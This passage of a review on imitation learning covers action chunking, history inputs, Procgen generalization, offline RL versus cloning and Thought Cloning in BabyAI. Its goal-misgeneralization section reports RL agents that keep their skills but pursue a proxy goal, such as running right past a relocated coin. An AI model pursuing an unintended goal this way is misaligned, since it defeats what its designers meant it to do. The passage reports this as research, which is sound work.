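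Park and Levine also suggest that overfitting may help a policy follow the nearest recorded demonstration closely, which would keep it in familiar states. They have only indirect evidence for this.

Surprisingly, more demonstrations sometimes produced worse policies. On a one-block task, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly but significantly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same script. On a second task, policies trained on 30,000 did worse than those trained on 10,000. The effect held on average over four independently generated datasets of each size. It also persisted in networks four times larger, so a shortage of capacity doesn't explain it, and no other explanation has been confirmed. In the chess study, however, success increased with the number of demonstrations, from 100 up to 10,000.

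### One action at a time

In *action chunking*, a policy predicts its next several actions from a single observation and carries out some or all of them before the next observation. Nearly all large robot policies now use it, even though it makes the robot slower to react. On two OCBench tasks with streaming data, policies that chose one action at a time almost completely failed, while policies that executed chunks of 25 actions (half a second of movement) worked.

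Action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at once, may reduce compounding error because the policy makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to go wrong. It may also help because a single-step policy cannot copy a non-Markovian demonstrator, whose next action depends on more than the current state. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opening a drawer. Human demonstrators reach the handle, pause for several steps and then pull. The scene looks the same throughout the pause, so a single-step policy can't tell whether the pause has just begun or is about to end. At best, it can choose randomly between waiting and pulling at each step, so its behavior soon diverges from the demonstrators'.

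To separate the two explanations, Lazzati and colleagues used a *delayed policy*, which chooses each action from an observation several steps old. It makes a decision at every step, just as a single-step policy does. But it can reproduce the pause, because the older observation shows the arm still on its way to the handle. They compared success rates on simulated tasks with human demonstrations, using the best delay and chunk length for each set of tasks:

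| Policy | Libero-90 (90 tasks) | Tool Hang (one precise assembly task) |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Random delay | 93.6% | 71.8% |

The Libero-90 results show that a policy can get the benefit of chunking without making fewer decisions. But compounding error still plays a part. Chunking helped considerably even on some tasks where a single-step policy could predict the demonstrator's actions about as well as a delayed policy could.

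Lazzati and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. A policy has made fewer mistakes earlier in an episode, so an older observation is more likely to resemble the demonstrations. For smooth, deterministic dynamics, they prove that a single-step policy's error can grow in proportion to 2^T over T steps. If a policy predicts the expert's actions well over the whole chunk, a delay or a chunk of k steps reduces the bound to the order of (k+1)^(T/k). The growth factor falls from about 10^30 to about 457,000 when T = 100 and k = 25. This is still far too large to predict real performance, but the bound is the same for chunks and delays, as one would expect if the benefit comes from using older observations.

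A fixed delay recovered only about half of the benefit on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an effect like that of an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose combined answer is usually better than any one member's. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from observations of many ages. Picking a delay at random at each step uses all these predictions, and it recovered most of the remaining benefit. Real ensembles of separately trained networks did better still, raising success on one two-armed task from 12.6% with ordinary chunking to 41.5%.

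When Park and Levine tried random delays on a block task, the policy did well, but not as well as with chunks. The control rate might explain the difference. Lazzati and colleagues found that delayed policies matched chunking at 15 to 20 actions per second, the rate of their main experiments, but not at 50 to 60. OCBench runs at 50 actions per second. At that rate, many consecutive actions probably belong to one human decision, or to one smooth curve in a script.

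Changing the demonstrator is another way to test both groups of explanations. Park and Levine "Markovianized" their data by having the script make a new plan at every step, so that no hidden plan carried over from one step to the next. This narrowed the gap between single-step and chunked policies but did not close it. They conclude that compounding error and non-Markovian demonstrations may both contribute.

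*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the demonstrator had a larger effect. Its policies took two frames as input, predicted 15 actions and executed between one and 15 of them before taking new frames. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, policies trained on a Markovian script did best when they executed just one action. After Zeng and colleagues added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the script, executing several actions worked best, as it did with human demonstrations. Policies that took new frames too often hovered over the table leg and repeatedly lined up the gripper, because two frames didn't show how long the attempt had lasted.

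With the non-Markovian script, three rounds of correcting the policies' mistakes using a variant of DAgger barely changed the best number of actions to execute. The corrections contained the same hidden pauses, so they did not remove the ambiguity.

The two studies disagree about whether chunks are still useful when the demonstrator is Markovian. This may be partly because Zeng and colleagues trained their policies to predict 15 actions even when the policies executed only one, whereas Park and Levine trained their single-step policies to predict only one. Lazzati and colleagues found that training on chunks improves a policy even if it then executes one action at a time.

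### Adding history

If a policy fails because it can't see what happened earlier, adding earlier states to its input could help. Park and Levine gave policies the previous 24 states as well as the current one, using streaming data. The policies fitted the demonstrations better by both measures of error, but their success rate sometimes fell. Overfitting can't be the reason, because the data were always fresh. The policies may have been copying their previous actions, or the longer input may have given rollouts more ways to differ from the demonstrations. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

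In one task from *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot types a seven-digit password on buttons that change position between episodes, so it has to remember how many it has pressed. The researchers trained a classifier to read this count from the policy's internal features. The classifier was accurate on expert recordings but much less accurate on the policy's own rollouts. For policies trained on 10-action chunks, its error was 7.2 times as high on rollouts as on expert recordings, compared with 2.9 times for 50-action chunks. Longer chunks thus seem to make a policy's use of history more reliable.

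They then tried to fix the problem by training the network to report the correct number of presses. This improved its count on held-out expert recordings, but on the policy's own rollouts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the task success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned a way of counting that worked only for the expert's histories.

Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the failure to demonstrations that cover too few of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. For example, a robot that misses an object twice before grasping it produces a history unlike any clean demonstration. Their method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), gives the policy only a few key moments from the past, such as each button press, which a vision-language model can pick out. The policy then receives similar inputs for clumsy and clean attempts. BPP outperformed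 policies given ordinary history on all three simulated tasks.

Zeng and colleagues had more success with ordinary history. With 1,000 demonstrations from their non-Markovian script, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. Their network processed recent and older frames separately, and training sometimes hid the recent frames' features so that the network could not ignore the older ones. It also predicted chunks, which the password experiment suggests helps. Whether history helps therefore depends on the network and on what it learns to predict.

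### Rescaling the inputs

In their simplest experiment, Park and Levine trained policies on the same streaming data and changed only the scaling of the inputs. They tried four scalings, including two that multiplied the standardized position coordinates by 0.1 and by 10. The inputs contained identical information in every case, and the training and validation metrics were almost indistinguishable, but success rates differed substantially.

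Park and Levine's explanation is that policies can act alike in the states the expert visited but differently in other states. For example, a policy that responds mainly to an object's position may cope better with new situations than one that responds mainly to the robot's joint angles. To check this, they had the script make new plans from states that the policies reached in their own rollouts. The distance between the policy's action and the script's action predicted success better than the error on held-out demonstrations did.

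This measurement is a continuous version of e′, the error rate in the DAgger bound. Its flaw is that the policy's action counts as an error even when the script chooses a different but equally good route.

### What more data can fix

More demonstrations fix some of these failures. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, policies that saw their previous action eventually caught up on some tasks, but on others they still failed with the largest datasets. Zeng and colleagues found that with 100 demonstrations, even policies trained on the Markovian script did best when they executed four actions at a time, but this advantage disappeared with 200 or more. On a real-robot mug-swapping task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that policies with ordinary history at first got worse with more demonstrations but eventually matched BPP.

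In OCBench, by contrast, three problems persisted even with practically unlimited data: single-step policies failed, adding history hurt performance, and results were sensitive to input scaling. The horizon-free guarantee does not rule out the first problem, because it assumes that the policy class contains the expert, and a policy that sees only the current state can't represent an expert script with a hidden plan.

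Missing information is a less convincing explanation for the other two. The history policies received more information than the single-step ones, and rescaling removed none. Policy-induced shift is a more likely explanation, because every new demonstration still came from the script.

RL might therefore fix some of these problems, but Park and Levine left it out of their study. They also tested each policy on the same kind of task it had trained on, so their results help explain policy-induced shift but can't show whether either method copes with task shift.

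## Unseen game levels as a test of both methods

Testing how well a policy performs on new tasks requires many tasks of the same kind and a strict separation between training and test tasks. Games meet both needs when a program generates their levels. The usual choice is Procgen, a set of 16 simple games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. In CoinRun, for example, the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In Heist, the player searches a maze for the keys to a locked gem. Within a game, each level has its own layout and artwork, but the rules and the reward stay the same.

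New levels from the same generator are in-distribution, so they are a milder test than a change of rules, but RL agents often fail on them.

### How many levels RL needs

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, and trained each agent for 200 million steps. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new levels. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

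In another experiment, the agents always met the training levels in the same order, and any failure ended the episode. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but their scores when the levels came in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. They had memorized levels despite having a correct reward and plenty of practice.

Even a modest score on new levels can be misleading, because random play may score just as well. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared PPO agents with random play on the same levels. In Heist, which gives a reward of 10 for the gem and 0 otherwise, agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on those levels, while random play averaged 3.54. On new levels, the agents averaged 3.00, no better than random play at 3.15.

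### Skilled play toward the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested RL agents on tasks that differed from training. They trained an agent on a version of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the intended goal. It differs from a *capability* failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

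The reward was correct, since the agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. But on every training level, "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. The same problem arose with the keep-right and law-following driving policies.

Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't remove this ambiguity. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the gap. The agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

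Training works better when the two goals sometimes require different actions. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough to produce an agent that could find coins anywhere.

The problem was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to guide a mouse to cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they spread the training cheese over a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied a similar maze in which only some training levels had the cheese away from the corner.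 Agents trained on randomly drawn levels did badly however widely those levels spread the cheese. Methods that favor levels with high *regret*, meaning a large shortfall from the best possible score, gave agents more practice on the informative levels, which in some cases corrected the goal.

When the training levels leave the goal ambiguous, the outcome depends on the network's own tendencies. Langosco and colleagues rewarded one agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the reward had not favored color over shape.

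Cloning offers no obvious protection. If an expert always runs right to reach a coin, its demonstrations are equally consistent with both goals.

### Cloning and offline RL on new levels

*Offline RL* is RL from stored logs. Many versions learn a *Q-value* for each action, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The policy then prefers actions with high Q-values. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) explains that this should let offline RL match or beat imitation even with much weaker data, though in practice it often does worse.

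*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) compared imitation learning with reinforcement learning on Procgen levels not used in training. For each game, the researchers trained a PPO agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps, then recorded a million steps of its play on those levels. They used these recordings to train one policy by behavioral cloning, three by offline RL (BCQ, CQL and IQL), and two transformer policies that also used the episode's history.

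Averaged over the 16 games, cloning beat all the other methods that used the recordings, on both training levels and new ones. The PPO agent that had supplied the recordings scored higher than cloning on both. Cloning also outscored all three offline RL methods on new levels in 12 of the 16 games (all but BigFish, BossFight, FruitBot and StarPilot), although some of the margins were tiny.

Expert recordings are a hard test for offline RL because nearly every recorded action is good, so the rewards add little information. Mediratta and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a mix of expert play and play from an earlier version of the agent that scored half as much. Cloning again scored higher on average, and it beat offline RL in the same 12 games. They also tested policies trained on human demonstrations in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where the policies had to follow new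 requests. Cloning beat both of the offline RL methods they tried there.

When training and testing used a single level, offline RL matched or beat cloning in most games with the mixed recordings, so faulty implementations probably don't explain its poor results elsewhere. Offline RL seems to do poorly when it has to learn many levels at once. In Miner, a digging game, cloning scored 12.36 on the 200 training levels, while the best offline RL method scored 8.48. With the mixed recordings, the average drop in score from training levels to new ones was about the same for every method.

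How a policy picks actions at test time may also have affected the comparison. A policy that outputs probabilities can either *sample* an action or act *greedily* by taking the most probable one. Keshari tested the same PPO agents both ways after 8 million steps of training and found consistent differences in five games. The table shows those results beside the scores from Mediratta and colleagues' expert recordings, all on new levels.

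| Game | Cloning | Best offline RL method | PPO, sampled | PPO, greedy | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 8.26 | 7.74 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Miner | 7.85 | 2.21 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Heist | 2.42 | 0.58 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| FruitBot | 21.18 | 25.22 | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |
| BossFight | 5.87 | 8.13 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.09 |

Cloning beat offline RL in the three games where sampling helped PPO, and lost in the two where greedy play helped. Offline RL policies commonly take the action with the highest Q-value. Mediratta and colleagues do not state whether they sampled from the cloned policies or played them greedily. If they sampled, part of cloning's advantage could come from sampling and not from better learning. This pattern could also be a coincidence, since Keshari's agents had trained for less time and their action probabilities were unusually spread out, which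 makes the choice between sampling and greedy play matter more. In Heist, none of the policies in the table beat random play, so the ranking there is weak evidence of which method generalizes.

Mediratta and colleagues also increased the recordings from one million to 10 million steps, still from 200 levels, but this helped only slightly. Spreading one million steps over as many as 100,000 levels substantially improved every method's scores on new levels. However, each set of recordings came from a PPO agent trained on the levels in that set. The agents trained on more levels had probably learned more general strategies, so the policies that copied them may have benefited from a better demonstrator as well as more varied data.

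### Why recorded rewards may not help

Offline RL has to estimate the value of actions that the demonstrator never took, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favors those whose values are overestimated. Suppose a game offers 15 actions, each truly worth 5 points, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 15 estimates will average about 6.7. An agent that can play the game will try that action, receive about 5 points and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't collect new data to correct the error.

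The usual remedy is *pessimism*, keeping the estimates for unrecorded actions low or avoiding those actions. BCQ, for instance, considers only actions that the dataset makes plausible in the current state. This keeps the policy close to the demonstrator, which limits how far it can improve on cloning.

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that such caution hurts offline RL on new levels. They argue that in an unfamiliar state, a cautious policy falls back on poor actions, whereas a cloned policy does what the expert did in the most similar training state. They did not test this explanation.

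In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that pessimism needs to be *even*, lowering the estimates equally in situations that call for the same behavior. They dispute the idea that too much pessimism is inherently the problem. In their example, a robot arm must reach the center of a circle from a shoulder position on the edge. The arm trains at four positions and must then work from any position. If the dataset covers one training position better than another, the estimates can differ between them even though the task is the same apart from a rotation.

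They proved that, under certain conditions, a policy trained on even estimates generalizes perfectly however pessimistic those estimates are, while mild but uneven pessimism can ruin generalization. The proofs assume infinitely wide networks and perfect performance on the training tasks. In experiments with ordinary networks, strong but even pessimism did little harm. The best remedy was to train the policy to act consistently across rotated versions of the same state. That requires knowing which situations are equivalent, which is easy for a rotating arm but much harder for two Heist mazes.

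Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, agree that classical offline RL fails in unseen environments, but the algorithms they propose for generalizing are also pessimistic. The 2025 and 2026 work supports Mediratta and colleagues' finding that standard offline RL generalizes poorly, but not their suggestion that caution itself is to blame.

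### Learning from reward and learning from one's own attempts

Offline RL adds only rewards to cloning, and DAgger adds only the learner's own attempts. Ordinary RL, or *online* RL, has both:

| | Learns from recordings | Learns from its own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert's actions as the target** | Behavioral cloning | DAgger |
| **Reward as the guide** | Offline RL | Online RL, such as PPO |

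In Procgen, methods that learned from recordings with rewards did no better on average than cloning, while PPO, which learned from rewards and its own attempts, did best. This suggests that the attempts matter, but PPO also had 25 million steps of experience, while the other methods had one million. Increasing the recordings to 10 million steps helped only a little, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain PPO's lead. Variety is a more likely explanation, because an agent in training reaches many states that a fully trained expert avoids.

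Mediratta and colleagues trained the offline methods on up to 10 million steps sampled from the PPO agent's whole training history, including its early blunders. Every method did badly, even on the training levels. Cloning would be expected to fail because it copies the blunders too. But offline RL also did badly, even though it had varied states and rewards to tell good play from bad. Another agent's mistakes may be less useful than the learner's own, since they don't show what would happen if the learner followed its own wrong estimates.

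*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* provides more direct evidence about what the attempts change. When offline RL agents went on to practice online, in many environments their action errors fell only in the states they reached during testing and stayed flat on both the training data and held-out recordings. This is what one would expect if practice corrects policy-induced shift, but it does not show that practice prepares an agent for new tasks.

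Practice may help even when it takes place in a simulated game. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses a fixed dataset to train a *world model*, a network that predicts how the game will respond to each action. The agent then practices inside this model. Without any further real play, it beat the offline RL methods on new levels in all seven Procgen games tested. However, the method also selects the most informative imagined situations, so some of the gain may come from the choice of what to practice.

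A DAgger agent trained on the same 200 levels would be a useful addition to Mediratta and colleagues' comparison, because it would learn from its own attempts but without a reward. If it matched PPO on new levels, the reward would not be needed to explain PPO's advantage over cloning.

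## A gridworld test of training on thoughts as well as actions

In Procgen, neither recorded rewards nor more recordings from the same levels improved performance much on new levels. Thought supervision instead adds information about what the demonstrator was trying to do at each step. Hu and Clune (2023) tested this in *Thought Cloning*, using a gridworld where the demonstrator was a program whose plans they could read directly. An earlier method had already applied the idea to search algorithms, with a control that the gridworld study lacks.

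### Copying a search procedure

Many expert recordings come from programs that plan before they act. For example, a program may solve a maze with *breadth-first search*, which marks the cells one step away, then the cells two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The program then traces the route back to find the right first move. Behavioral cloning trains a model on the maze and the move, without the search that produced the move.

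In 2022, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, proposed copying the search as well. Their method, *procedure cloning*, saves a series of snapshots x_0, …, x_L of the program's work. In its simpler form, the policy learns to predict each snapshot from the one before and the action from the last one:

$$p(a, x \mid s) = p(x_0 \mid s)\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(x_\ell \mid x_{\ell-1})\; p(a \mid x_L)$$

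In the maze task, each snapshot is a grid showing which cells the search has reached, which move led to each one, and which cells lie on the route back. At test time, the network receives a new maze, generates the snapshots itself without the search program, and reads off the move once the route back reaches the agent's cell.

Yang and colleagues trained policies on at most 40 mazes and tested them on ten new ones. Behavioral cloning solved nearly all its training mazes but none of the new 32-by-32-cell mazes. Procedure cloning reached 100% success on new mazes.

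The extra labels alone don't explain this. Another policy received the same information in training because it had to predict the search grid as a side task, but its action did not depend on that prediction. The side task helped in 16-by-16 mazes but not in the larger ones, where the policy apparently had to compute its action through the intermediate steps.

The maze is a favorable case for procedure cloning, however, because the rule for extending a search by one cell is the same at every cell of every maze, and the method applies one network repeatedly to carry it out. Yang and colleagues also tried a value iteration network, which has planning built into its design but does not learn from search snapshots. It generalized poorly, so a suitable design is not enough by itself.

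The gains were smaller when the intermediate steps contained less of the solution. In a simulated task where two robot arms sweep particles into bowls, the only intermediate step was the position of the next target. Procedure cloning got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. In five miniature Atari games, the policies learned from a tree-search program that had played without randomness. Procedure cloning scored highest both when the games sometimes repeated the previous action at random and when they became harder over time.

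Yang and colleagues acknowledge that generating the intermediate steps takes extra computation, and that an engineer must work out how to write each algorithm's steps as a sequence. Thought Cloning uses ordinary language for that sequence, so in principle it could work with any demonstrator who can explain what they are doing.

### BossLevel and its solver

Hu and Clune ran their experiments in BabyAI, a set of 19 gridworld levels in which an agent follows written instructions. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built it to measure how many examples an agent needs to learn such tasks. The hardest level, BossLevel, has nine rooms joined by doors, some locked, and contains colored balls, boxes and keys.

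Each *mission* combines up to four tasks. A task can be going to an object, picking one up, opening a door, or putting one object next to another. The word "and" joins two tasks that the agent may do in either order, while "then" or "after" fixes the order. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven square of cells in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. It may also have to find a key or move a ball out of the way, even if the mission doesn't mention either.

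BabyAI includes a hand-written solver that can complete any mission. It keeps a *stack* of subgoals, which is a list where the newest item gets done first. If a locked door blocks the route, the solver puts finding the key on top of the stack and returns to its earlier subgoal afterwards. It plans using only the cells it has already seen, but it remembers all of them, and it receives the mission in a structured form that it can't misread.

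Hu and Clune wrote rules that translated the solver's internal state into a short sentence at each step, such as "open red door to explore". Each sentence gives the current subgoal and its purpose, because the solver might open the same door either to explore or because the mission requires it. They recorded a million trajectories this way. To imitate messy human data, they gave every step a 1% chance of starting a burst of one to six random actions with a random thought attached.

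These thoughts are labels for the subgoal that a program was working on. No person supplied any of them, although the paper's subtitle refers to human thinking.

### The two components and the loss

A Thought Cloning policy has two parts. At every step, the *upper-level component* reads the mission, the observations so far and its own earlier thoughts, and writes a new thought. The *lower-level component* reads the mission, the observations so far and the current thought, and chooses an action. With m for the mission, o for observations, z for thoughts and a for actions, Hu and Clune minimize

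$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\alpha\log \pi_u(z_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, z_{1:t-1}) \;-\; \log \pi_l(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, z_t)\Big]$$

over the weights of both parts. They set α to 2, so the thought term counts double. Suppose the upper-level component gives the solver's thought a probability of 0.5, and the lower-level component gives the solver's action a probability of 0.9. That step adds about 1.5 to the loss, and nearly all of it comes from the thought.

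The behavioral cloning baseline is the lower-level component without the thought input. Both methods use a network design from *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020), which has a memory that carries information from one step to the next. The baseline can therefore form plans in that memory, but it gets no labels for them. At test time, both policies receive the same mission and observations, and Thought Cloning has to generate all its thoughts itself.

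### From the solver's thoughts to the policy's own

Hu and Clune first gave the lower-level component the correct thought from the recording at every step throughout training. Training a model on correct earlier outputs in place of its own is called *teacher forcing*. The policy did well in training but often failed in tests because it got stuck on wrong thoughts.

*Supplementary Material for Thought Cloning* (2023) contains transcripts of this failure. In one, the mission includes going to a purple door and then, among other things, fetching a blue box. After reaching the door, the agent switches at step 53 to the thought of picking up the blue box. It keeps that thought for more than 2,800 steps, until the episode times out.

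According to Hu and Clune, the policy had not learned to abandon incorrect thoughts because it had never practiced with them. The copycat problem may also have contributed. In one published demonstration, the thought changes only 23 times in 213 steps, so a network that repeated its previous thought would be right at about nine steps in ten. Under teacher forcing, the previous thought always comes from the solver, so repeating it causes few errors in training. In a test, repeating the previous thought preserves the agent's mistakes, much as repeating the last action kept the car braking in Spencer and colleagues' example.

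Hu and Clune next tried switching abruptly from the solver's thoughts to the policy's own. The agent then wrote nonsense such as "pickup door door", and the example mission again ran out of time. A gradual switch worked, in which the policy received only the solver's thoughts early in training and the share of its own thoughts then rose steadily to 100%. On the same mission, this agent also had the premature thought about the blue box at step 53, but it gave up after 78 steps, explored further and finished at step 624.

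The gradual change resembles DAgger applied to thoughts, since the policy's inputs include its own mistakes while the recording still supplies the right answers. The resemblance does not extend to actions. During training, the next observation always follows from the solver's action, so a wrong thought never leads the agent into the wrong room. The method therefore does not correct for the shift in observations that the policy's own actions cause.

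### Results on ordinary missions

Hu and Clune trained each policy five times on the million trajectories and tested it on 512 new missions from the same distribution. Thought Cloning completed 96.2% of them and behavioral cloning 91.2%.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For the end of training, Hu and Clune report a p-value of 0.008 from a test that ranks the individual runs. With five runs per method, that is the lowest value a two-sided version of the test can give, and it occurs only when every run of one method beats every run of the other.

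Thought Cloning has about four times as many parameters as the baseline and receives more data per episode. Hu and Clune therefore trained several alternatives on actions alone:

| Policy | Parameters | Training episodes | Success (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2 ± 0.9% |
| Same, twice the data | 20.6 million | 2 million | 91.4 ± 1.7% |
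| Larger behavioral cloning network | 83.9 million | 1 million | 91.9 ± 2.1% |
| Same, twice the data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7 ± 1.0% |
| Thought Cloning network without the thought loss | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5 ± 12.4% |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million, with thoughts | 96.2 ± 0.8% |

Quadrupling the network's size and doubling the data together added only 1.5 percentage points, while training on thoughts added 5.0. Neither the network's size nor the number of recorded actions therefore explains the result on ordinary missions.

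The network without the thought loss is a less useful control than the larger cloning networks, even though its design is nearly identical to Thought Cloning's. Its upper-level component passes unlabelled numbers to the lower one instead of words. It did far worse than the small baseline, and its results varied widely between runs, which suggests that it was hard to train. Comparing Thought Cloning with this network alone would make the benefit of thoughts look like 31 points.

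Even in that comparison, the two methods differed in their training settings as well as their use of thoughts. Thought Cloning's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, peaked at 0.0005, ten times the baseline's rate of 0.00005. Thought Cloning also updated the weights after every 180 episodes, compared with 296 for the baseline, so it made about 1.6 times as many updates from the same data.

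Hu and Clune report that Thought Cloning learned much faster and finished with a higher score. The settings cast most doubt on the claim about speed, since larger and more frequent adjustments could speed up learning by themselves. They are less likely to explain the final result. Hui and colleagues had used the same low learning rate for cloning on BossLevel and reached 90.4% in a single run, so Hu and Clune's baseline was at least as good as the published one. The network without the thought loss used Thought Cloning's settings and did badly, so those settings do not help every network. But cloning might be able to do better than either baseline. Training the larger cloning network at several learning rates would show whether it can, but Hu and Clune do not report such a test.

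Network design can matter more than training on thoughts. *Think Before You Act* (2023), a concurrent study, also trained a policy on a million BossLevel episodes with language descriptions. Hu and Clune report that the policy reached 85.2%, which is higher than the 77% Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues got from plain cloning in 2018 but lower than the result of plain cloning with the improved 2020 network.

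### Longer and more complex missions

To test task shift, Hu and Clune sorted missions on two scales. *Behavioral difficulty* is the number of steps the solver needs, which ranges from about 20 to more than 500. *Cognitive difficulty* is the complexity of the instruction. Each task to go to an object, pick one up or open a door adds 1 to the score, and each task to put one object next to another adds 2. Requiring the tasks to be done in a particular order adds 1.

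For example, a mission to put a key beside the blue ball and also pick up the green key scores 2 + 1 = 3. Joining the two tasks with "and" adds nothing because the agent can do them in either order. The mission in the stuck agent's transcript scores 6, from two tasks of putting one object beside another (4), one of going to a door (1), and a required order (1). The maximum is 9, because a mission can contain at most four tasks and one "then" or "after".

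Hu and Clune call a mission out-of-distribution if its behavioral difficulty is above 175 or its cognitive difficulty is 4 or more. The key-and-ball mission is easy on the cognitive scale but out-of-distribution on the behavioral one, because its recorded solution takes 213 steps, including some random ones.

"Out-of-distribution" here means uncommon in training, which is weaker than the usual sense of coming from a different distribution. The training missions have an average cognitive difficulty of 2.7 with a standard deviation of 1.6. Since scores range from 1 to 9, at least about 4% of missions must score 4 or more to produce those figures. The million demonstrations must therefore have included tens of thousands of missions that count as out-of-distribution.

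The extremes were much rarer. Hu and Clune estimate that a training mission had less than a 0.016% chance of scoring 9 and less than a 0.0057% chance of needing more than 425 steps. At those rates, a million demonstrations could still include up to about 160 missions of the first kind and 57 of the second. Because even these missions use the same rules, objects and vocabulary as the rest, the experiment tests whether a policy can handle longer missions and rarer combinations of familiar tasks, but not whether it can handle a new kind of door.

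In the *zero-shot* test, the policies faced these missions without further training. Hu and Clune plot the success rates without listing them, but report that Thought Cloning did significantly better at every difficulty level on both scales. They also report that its lead grew as missions became harder, though a lead in success rates can widen just because there are more chances to fail in longer missions. The test did not include the larger cloning networks, so the controls for size and data cover only ordinary missions.

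Hu and Clune then trained both policies further on the harder missions, with 15 passes at each difficulty level. Thought Cloning again did significantly better at every level except cognitive difficulty 4, where both methods were nearly perfect. The missions were familiar after this training, so the result shows how well each method adapts to new data. If Thought Cloning again received the solver's thoughts, as the description of the training suggests, it also had more information about the new missions.

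### Replacing the policy's thoughts with the solver's

In another condition, Hu and Clune gave the lower-level component the solver's thoughts during the test, and it performed almost perfectly even on the hardest missions. Only the source of the thoughts had changed, so the weakness is in the upper-level component, which normally writes them.

The result also suggests how thoughts could help with task shift. A mission with a cognitive difficulty of 9 is rare, but the thoughts needed to complete it are common, such as opening a green door to explore. If the thoughts are right, the lower-level component has to do a series of short, familiar jobs. The unfamiliar part of the mission is choosing the next job, which the solver does in this condition, keeping track of where the agent has been and which tasks remain.

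Hu and Clune conclude that training the thought-writing component on vast amounts of human thought should make the agent drastically more capable. The experiment shows how much an agent could gain from better thoughts, but not that training on human recordings would produce them.

This matters only if the agent's actions depend on its thoughts. The lower-level component also sees the mission and the observations, so it could have learned to ignore the thoughts. Two other tests suggest that it did not. Even on hard missions, the agent almost always stated actions such as picking up an object or opening a door in its thoughts before taking them. Hu and Clune also stopped the agent whenever its thoughts included an action they had declared unsafe, such as touching a red item, and this prevented nearly all such actions. These tests show that the thoughts predict the actions. The solver-thought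 condition is stronger evidence that the actions depend on the thoughts, because changing the thoughts changed how well the agent acted.

### The plan inside the labels

Hu and Clune attribute the improvement to thinking in language. A simpler possibility is that the thoughts reveal the solver's plan, and that any label for the plan would also produce the improvement.

The solver is a non-Markovian demonstrator, like the scripts in Park and Levine's experiments. Its next action depends on a stack of subgoals that the agent's view does not show. When the solver turns away from a visible box, a policy trained only on actions has to infer whether the solver is exploring, looking for a key, or doing an earlier task first. Thought Cloning's training data includes the answer at every step. Doubling the number of recorded actions would not supply this information directly.

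A result from the original BabyAI study suggests that the solver is hard to imitate from actions alone. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues also recorded demonstrations from agents trained with RL. On the easiest level they tested this way, a cloned policy needed about 1,500 to 2,100 of these demonstrations to reach 99% success, compared with 8,400 to 12,400 from the solver. They suggest the RL-trained agents were easier to copy because they had the same network design as the learner. Training on thoughts might therefore help less when the demonstrator resembles the policy being trained. However, the RL-trained agents' advantage was smaller on the other two levels, and all three levels were far simpler than BossLevel.

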